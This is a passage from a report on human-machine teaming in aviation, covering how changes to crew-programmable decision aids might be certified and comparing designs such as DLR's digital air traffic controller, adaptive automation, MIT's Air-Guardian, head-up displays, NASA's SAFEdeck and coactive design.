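A computer can do the first two steps with little human effort, but the third needs someone who understands both the operation and the logic. An airline that relied on the translator in place of other checks would probably also have to show that the translator was dependable. Under DO-178C's supplement on formal methods, such proofs can count towards certification, but this copilot was a research prototype and would still need all the other evidence.

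### Four changes

The table applies the texts to four changes. It assumes an aid built into the aircraft, except for the assistant, which could also run on a tablet.

| Change | What the texts settle | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot moves a weight | Use within the approved range needs no new review | The manufacturer has to verify combinations of weights or protect hard limits from them |
| An airline adds a play | The airline may add it if the approved design makes plays user-modifiable | A play that changes how crews fly probably needs operational approval too |
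| An airline edits an assistant's instructions | DO-178C's general rules apply to built-in software, but neither authority has finished specific rules for language models | Each edit needs testing as a new version |
| A manufacturer retrains a model | The manufacturer has to assess the change and verify the result | Little of the old test evidence carries over |

Moving a weight is the easiest case because the program stays the same. The main danger is that the setting carries over to the next flight. If one crew raises the weight of passenger services and the slider stays there, the next crew could face an emergency with priorities that nobody aboard chose. The aid should return to its presets after each flight and show when a weight differs from them.

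Whether an airline may add a new play itself depends on what the play contains. If the airline puts existing tasks in a new order and keeps every value within the approved limits, it is using the editor as intended. If its play for a cargo fire exceeds the limit for flying with the flaps out, as some of Pritchett's pilots did on purpose, the protected planner should reject it and the airline would have to go to the manufacturer. According to the 2003 order, changes to an operator's aircraft-specific procedures might also need operational approval, which could apply to plays because they are very close to procedures.

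The airline could have a language model draft the play. In EASA's view, an AI tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. That verification is feasible because the play is short and readable. The airline would then rely on its reviewers and would have to give them enough time.

A protected part is less effective when someone edits the assistant's written instructions, even though this looks like a smaller job. A manufacturer can prevent the assistant from sending commands to the autopilot, but the pilot still receives its answers and may act on them. An edit meant only to shorten those answers could remove a safety warning without breaching any barrier between programs. Running the assistant on a tablet avoids part of the certification process, but the airline would still have to show that a wrong answer has no more than a minor effect.

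A regulator could reasonably let an airline choose among sets of instructions that the supplier had tested, much as the FAA once accepted verified sets of values. Letting the airline edit the instructions freely would be harder to justify. The approved display could also show the relevant handbook page beside every answer, so that the pilot would have a source unaffected by the edit.

The manufacturer is responsible for retraining the model. Under the FAA's circular, a manufacturer that changes previously approved software analyses the impact to decide what to verify again. With ordinary code, engineers can often trace an edit to the functions that depend on it. Retraining, however, can alter any of a model's weights, and a model that improves on cargo fires may get worse at medical diversions. The manufacturer would therefore have to repeat most of the tests of the model's behaviour and,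 under EASA's approach, also account for the new training data. Tests of the display and of the protected runway limits could remain valid if the model's connections to them had not changed.

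## Other designs for human-machine teaming

Someone has to think of each change to an aid that crews can reprogram, test it and perhaps get it approved. Other designs require less programming from users. The software may share the work like a colleague, adjust to the operator's state or take over when the operator's attention lapses. It can also sharpen the pilot's own perception or do one fixed part of the job. Some of the most recent experiments come from air traffic control, where staff are scarce.

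### A digital colleague for air traffic controllers

In Europe, two controllers usually share a sector, a block of airspace with fixed boundaries. One instructs the pilots while the other coordinates with neighbouring sectors. Europe is short of about 700 controllers, according to Böhm, Meier and colleagues in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*. *Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"* reports that limits on air traffic control, particularly staff shortages, cause delays that cost airlines about €1.9 billion a year.

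DLR wants one person to be able to run a sector. In its earlier simulations, a single controller with new assistance tools handled up to 80 per cent of a sector's declared capacity, but using so many tools created extra work. DLR therefore developed a digital controller called DIRC, which takes the flights it can handle and sends commands directly to those aircraft. The human handles the other flights and supervises DIRC.

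DLR reports that in simulations, human and digital controllers together managed up to 25 per cent more traffic than the current maximum for a sector. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, an announcement for an exhibition stand, adds that European controllers took part and handled the traffic safely. This would be a large gain if it holds up, but "up to" describes the best case, and DLR's summary gives neither the average nor the number of controllers. The official maximum is also a planning limit, so a fair test would give the same heavy traffic to two human controllers.

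*The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload* (Hunger and Materne, 2025) compared twelve controllers working alone and in pairs, without a digital controller. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly, but they took longer to answer the regular workload question when they were alone. This suggests that working alone left them with less attention to spare, which they may not have noticed. Supervising DIRC would take up some of what remained.

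Böhm and colleagues tested two ways for a controller to follow what DIRC is doing. One used flight strips, the rows of text controllers use to track each flight, and coloured DIRC's flights green. The other showed a copy of the radar picture on a separate display. Both described DIRC's planned action and let the controller accept or decline it. Four controllers and six other experts looked at a still picture of traffic, spent about 19 seconds dealing with a request from DIRC, and then looked back at the picture, in which something had changed.

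| DIRC's request concerned | Changes noticed with flight strips | Changes noticed with separate display |
|---|---|---|
| A conflict between aircraft | 100% | 88% |
| An emergency | 44% | 63% |
| A more direct route | 56% | 38% |

On average, participants missed about a third of the changes. The researchers did not measure how many changes participants would have missed without a request from DIRC, so the interruption may not have caused this. Still, supervising a digital colleague takes the human's eyes off the traffic, which a capacity figure does not measure.

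The separate display also had settings for dividing the work by area, by time or by aircraft. One proposal was to give DIRC everything above 36,500 feet. Participants liked the clear boundary but thought it would be a hindrance during an emergency. Böhm and colleagues do not describe a way for a controller to change how DIRC solves a problem.

### Merlin and the dispute over single-pilot airliners

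The closest thing to DIRC in a cockpit is the automated pilot from the American company Merlin Labs. A CNN reporter joined a test flight in a Cessna Caravan. The system listened to a mock controller's spoken instructions and answered over the radio in a computerised voice. It turned to the new course when the test pilot said "Authorize", and later landed in a slight crosswind. In Miller's scheme for Playbook, this arrangement is "approval" authority. The pilot hears the instruction and can withhold consent, but CNN mentions no way to edit the system's plan.

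Merlin says it has completed hundreds of test flights, and it has a contract worth more than $100 million to eventually bring the technology to US Air Force C-130 cargo planes. The flights are evidence that the system can fly an aircraft. A safety case would also need data on how often the system misunderstood a controller and whether the pilot noticed.

Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, argues that human error still causes 80 per cent of aviation accidents. That figure leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* describes a 2010 engine explosion on a Qantas A380 carrying 469 people. Debris cut hundreds of cables, so the automation received false readings and flooded the crew with advice. Some of it was dangerous, such as a suggestion to move fuel from intact tanks into damaged ones. The crew ignored this advice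 and landed safely.

Merlin says that pilotless passenger flights are far off, but parts of the industry hope to fly airliners with one pilot to cut costs and ease a pilot shortage. At first, two pilots would take off and land together, but only one would be on duty during the cruise while the other rested. If that proved safe, manufacturers could build airliners with a single pilot's seat, and the pilot might have help from the ground.

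Pilots' unions oppose both steps. They ask who would fly if the only pilot fell ill and whether the software could cope with a badly damaged aircraft. They also see the plan as a move towards pilotless aircraft. Sami Makaleinen, a computer scientist who spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on the subject, added that pilots not only share tasks but also keep each other calm and alert, notice signs of illness and check what they think they heard or saw.

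The pilots' checks on each other are the most relevant part of this for a decision aid, and the accidents near Vienna and Cali give mixed evidence on them. At Cali, neither pilot checked the new course. Near Vienna, the A310's co-pilot warned the captain about the fuel figure, but the captain did not believe him. Without a second pilot, nobody aboard would have raised the point.

On 18 June 2025 EASA sided with the unions for the time being. It concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot during the cruise was as safe as flying with two. It also found that current automation could not cope well enough with a pilot who was incapacitated, tired or newly woken. New cockpit technology could change EASA's position, but it probably would not persuade Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, who told CNN that technology will "never be a substitute"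 for pilots. The European Cockpit Association, another pilots' union, welcomed the finding but expects commercial pressure to bring the idea back.

### Automation that reads the operator's state

A human colleague can see when someone is struggling, but adaptive automation would need to measure it. In *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025) review assistants for pilots and controllers and note that these assistants might allow smaller crews.

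*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a system that guides a pilot through a checklist in virtual reality. Sensors under the headset use near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Software uses the readings to label the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded. A language model chooses the guidance according to 28 written strategies. It mainly shows an overloaded pilot a ghostly hand pointing at the correct control, and adds speech and text when the pilot is underloaded.

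Eight licensed pilots prepared a simulated Black Hawk helicopter for flight under three conditions: with the checklist alone, with hints in a random form, and with the adaptive guidance. The adaptive guidance kept their working memory in the optimal state more often than either alternative. But the pilots made about one and a half times as many errors with it as with the checklist alone, a statistically significant difference. They were not significantly faster either, contrary to the paper's abstract and conclusion.

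Pilots made about as many errors with random hints as with adaptive ones, so giving hints at all may be the problem. The researchers suspect that guidance made the pilots complacent. If so, a pilot can look comfortable on a brain scan while working carelessly, and a system that aims for comfort will make the problem worse. The language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, also repeatedly confused attention with perception. Newer models might avoid this mistake, but they would still depend on the same labels. The paper describes no control that would let a pilot correct a wrong label.

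CODA, a European research project, gives the operator more control. Its assistant for air traffic controllers can take over routine tasks, such as preparing a change of transponder code, but leaves keeping aircraft apart to the human. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, define three modes:

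| Mode | What the assistant does | What the controller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Assign every task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over a task | Approve or reject |
| Proactive-Strong | Starts taking over a task and announces it | Veto the change or take the task back |

The assistant chooses a mode by rating traffic, task load and the controller's mental strain from 1 (low) to 3 (high), both now and for the near future. For each of the three it calculates

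score = *w* × current level + (1 − *w*) × predicted level

and it acts on the highest score. Suppose *w* is 0.6, traffic is medium now and the forecast is high. The traffic score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. With invented thresholds of 2.0 for Proactive-Light and 2.6 for Proactive-Strong, the assistant would recommend taking a task. Once traffic is high now as well, the score reaches 3 and the assistant can start taking tasks, provided that its estimate of strain is reliable. The score has to stay past a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes, so that the assistant does not keep switching back and forth.

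Because the formula uses the highest score, a controller whose strain reads as high in light traffic also scores 3, and the assistant could start taking tasks based on the strain reading alone. Veyrié and colleagues write that strain should count only when traffic or tasks are demanding too, but this formula contains no such condition. The rule is short and readable, so a reviewer can find the gap on paper.

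Controllers can see the current mode, who owns each task and a brief reason for a change, such as high predicted traffic. They can also reverse the change. The designers control the thresholds and weights, and collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers to help tune them.

In March 2025, four controllers in Madrid tested a simpler prototype that assigned whole flights to the human or the AI. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic, less stress and fatigue, and better situational awareness. The number of flights through the sector did not measurably increase. Mental workload did not change significantly either, partly because the controllers had to monitor the AI's flights. A CODA news item nevertheless lists workload among the improvements.

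The system was better at measuring strain than at forecasting it. Bonelli considers the real-time readings reliable, but the system predicted stress and vigilance less accurately than workload and fatigue. Controllers can veto a badly timed offer of help, but the veto doesn't address cases where the system fails to offer help when it is needed.

### A guardian that takes the controls

Air-Guardian, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 2023, goes further by intervening in the flying. According to MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation*, an eye tracker records where the pilot is looking, while a second program marks the parts of the camera image that most influence the system's neural network. The human steers if the two agree, but the computer quickly takes over if the pilot seems to have missed something.

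The developers report that the guardian made flights less risky and reached more of the target points in field tests, but the announcement includes no figures. It also includes little about what the pilot can see. Feedback from the tests included a suggestion to add a bar showing when the guardian has control. The announcement describes no setting that the pilot can change.

Gaze is a weak guide to whether a pilot understands the situation. The A310's captain repeatedly looked at a fuel figure that was wrong, and a guardian with the same fuel data would have detected no disagreement between them. When the human and the machine look at different things, the difference does not show which of them is right.

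James Blundell of Cranfield University studies how pilots react when lightning strikes or an engine explodes. Researchers are investigating whether an AI co-pilot could detect from facial temperature, gaze and speech that the human pilot is in shock, but Blundell told Communications of the ACM that the work was at a very early stage.

### Weiser's cockpit without a copilot

At a 1992 event on software agents, the computer researcher Mark Weiser objected to the idea of a machine colleague. Litt (2025) retells Weiser's example in *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs*. A virtual copilot that detects another aircraft on a collision course would shout at the pilot to go right and down. Weiser instead wanted a cockpit that makes pilots so aware of nearby traffic that they would avoid it as naturally as they avoid walking into a wall.

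Litt's modern example is the head-up display (HUD), which projects the horizon, altitude and other flight data onto a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. The pilot can use it without making requests or following instructions. Litt compares it to a spellchecker, which underlines a doubtful word and leaves the writer to decide whether to change it.

Neither Weiser's example nor Litt's essay includes an experiment. Constraint-based displays are closely related. The Delft pilots made better decisions with such a display than with a suggestion, but no better than with a plain map.

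The collision example also suits Weiser's case unusually well, because a display can show another aircraft's position. But somebody has to predict a queue that will form at Hanover in an hour, and the pilot then has to decide whether to believe the prediction. A HUD makes information easy to see but gives the pilot no way to correct it.

Litt concedes that a virtual copilot may suit routine, predictable work, such as flying straight and level, and would keep the HUD for situations like a landing in the Hudson River after a bird strike. But the same pilot has to handle both kinds of flying. Someone who has supervised an autopilot for hours may be slow to understand a sudden emergency and out of practice at flying by hand.

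### Fixed roles in NASA's SAFEdeck

In *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*, Schutte, Goodrich and Williams object to automating everything a machine can do, because it leaves the pilot with unrelated tasks that are often the hardest. They designed a cockpit in which the pilot makes every major change of path by hand. The automation follows the path between these changes, keeps track of what comes next and gives increasingly urgent alerts if the pilot forgets a turn.

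The pilot hands the flying over to the automation by steering the aircraft onto a route, selecting that route and pulling a trigger on the stick. The pilot can direct the aircraft only with the stick and throttle. Dialing in a new heading is possible, but it only sets a target to fly towards. The automation normally keeps control until the pilot takes it, and the pilot can always override it.

This would have made the mistake near Cali easier to notice. After entering the letter R, a SAFEdeck pilot would have had to turn the aircraft east by hand before the automation offered to fly to the wrong beacon. With the runway straight ahead, that turn would have felt wrong to most pilots. The design offers less protection against errors that require no turn, such as the A310's fuel figure.

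The evidence comes from a simulator experiment first reported in 2012. Twenty-four experienced pilots without instrument ratings flew four flights of about an hour each, using manual control, full automation or a simplified SAFEdeck. With SAFEdeck, they noticed an automation failure sooner than with full automation, and they reported less mental demand and effort than when flying manually. They preferred SAFEdeck to both alternatives. Many other differences were not significant, and Schutte and colleagues do not state in their summary how many seconds sooner the pilots noticed the failure. Airline pilots with years of experience with full automation might respond differently.

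Pilots can see the available routes on the map and change the path at any time by flying another one, but they cannot change the division of roles. If a pilot stops responding, the automation departs from its usual role, declares an emergency and lands at the nearest suitable airport. A pilot who recovers can override it. Advocates of single-pilot airliners would need something similar, but Schutte and colleagues report no test of this function.

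### Coactive design

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed coactive design largely through work with robots. It starts from the cases in which one partner could help the other, which fixed roles cannot fully cover. For each part of a task, the designer asks who can do it, who could assist and what each would need from the other, then turns the answers into requirements for the interface.

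The method requires partners to be observable, predictable and directable. The A310's flight management system failed on all three. Its crew could not see what the fuel calculation left out, easily predict when an invalid figure would stay on the screen, or direct the system to use a higher fuel burn.

Coactive design is a method for finding requirements, so it does not determine how much a pilot should be able to see or change. It has been used mostly in robotics. A useful cockpit experiment would compare two aids with the same planner, one designed with the method and one without, and include cases where the aids give bad advice.

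### What combines with a crew-changeable aid

Displays that extend perception are the easiest to combine with an aid that crews can change. If a pilot enters a fuel penalty for the landing gear, the map can immediately shrink the area within range, and a mistyped factor could leave that area suspiciously large. The display and the aid compete only for space and attention, but some of the Munich pilots found this to be a real limit.

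Coactive design requires a machine partner that people can inspect, direct and predict. An aid that crews can inspect and reprogram meets the first two requirements almost by definition. Predictability is harder, because each edit makes the aid behave as whoever made it expects but may surprise everyone else, including the other pilot. To meet all three requirements, the aid has to show both pilots what has changed since they last used it.

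SAFEdeck works well with an aid that helps the crew choose an airport, but badly with one that also flies the aircraft there. A crew could adjust the ranking of airports, pick a runway and then fly each major turn themselves. If a play hands the whole diversion to the autopilot, the pilot loses the manual turns that are supposed to maintain skill and attention. The play could stop before each turn and wait for the pilot, but it would then save much less time.

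Pilots can also modify an automated co-pilot, as the Playbook simulator showed. This becomes a problem when the automation replaces the second pilot, because nobody else can check the remaining pilot's edits and the software has to keep working when that pilot is asleep or unconscious. Its emergency behaviour therefore cannot depend on whatever that pilot last changed, so designers would have to lock the most important functions.

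With adaptive automation, the crew and the software may change the same setting. Suppose a pilot hides the ranking of airports to think without it. The sensors register the strain of thinking, and the software brings the ranking back. The simplest rule is that a pilot's choice stands until the pilot cancels it, and the software may only suggest a change. CODA's Proactive-Light mode comes close to this. The rule makes adaptive automation less appealing, because a pilot who is too busy to answer the suggestion gets no help.

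A guardian that watches the pilot's eyes is the hardest to reconcile with an editable aid. Editing a plan means looking at a screen for several seconds, which the guardian treats as a lapse, so it could take the controls from a pilot who is busy correcting the software. Designers could have the guardian detect when the editing screen is in use, but a pilot absorbed in that screen may really have missed something outside. They also have to decide whether the crew may change the guardian's limits. If the limits are editable, a hurried pilot can remove the protection, but if they are fixed, a faulty sensor can make the guardian counteract a crew whose judgment is correct, as happened with MCAS on the 737 MAX. SAFEdeck addresses this by letting the pilot overpower the automation with the stick, which requires no editing.
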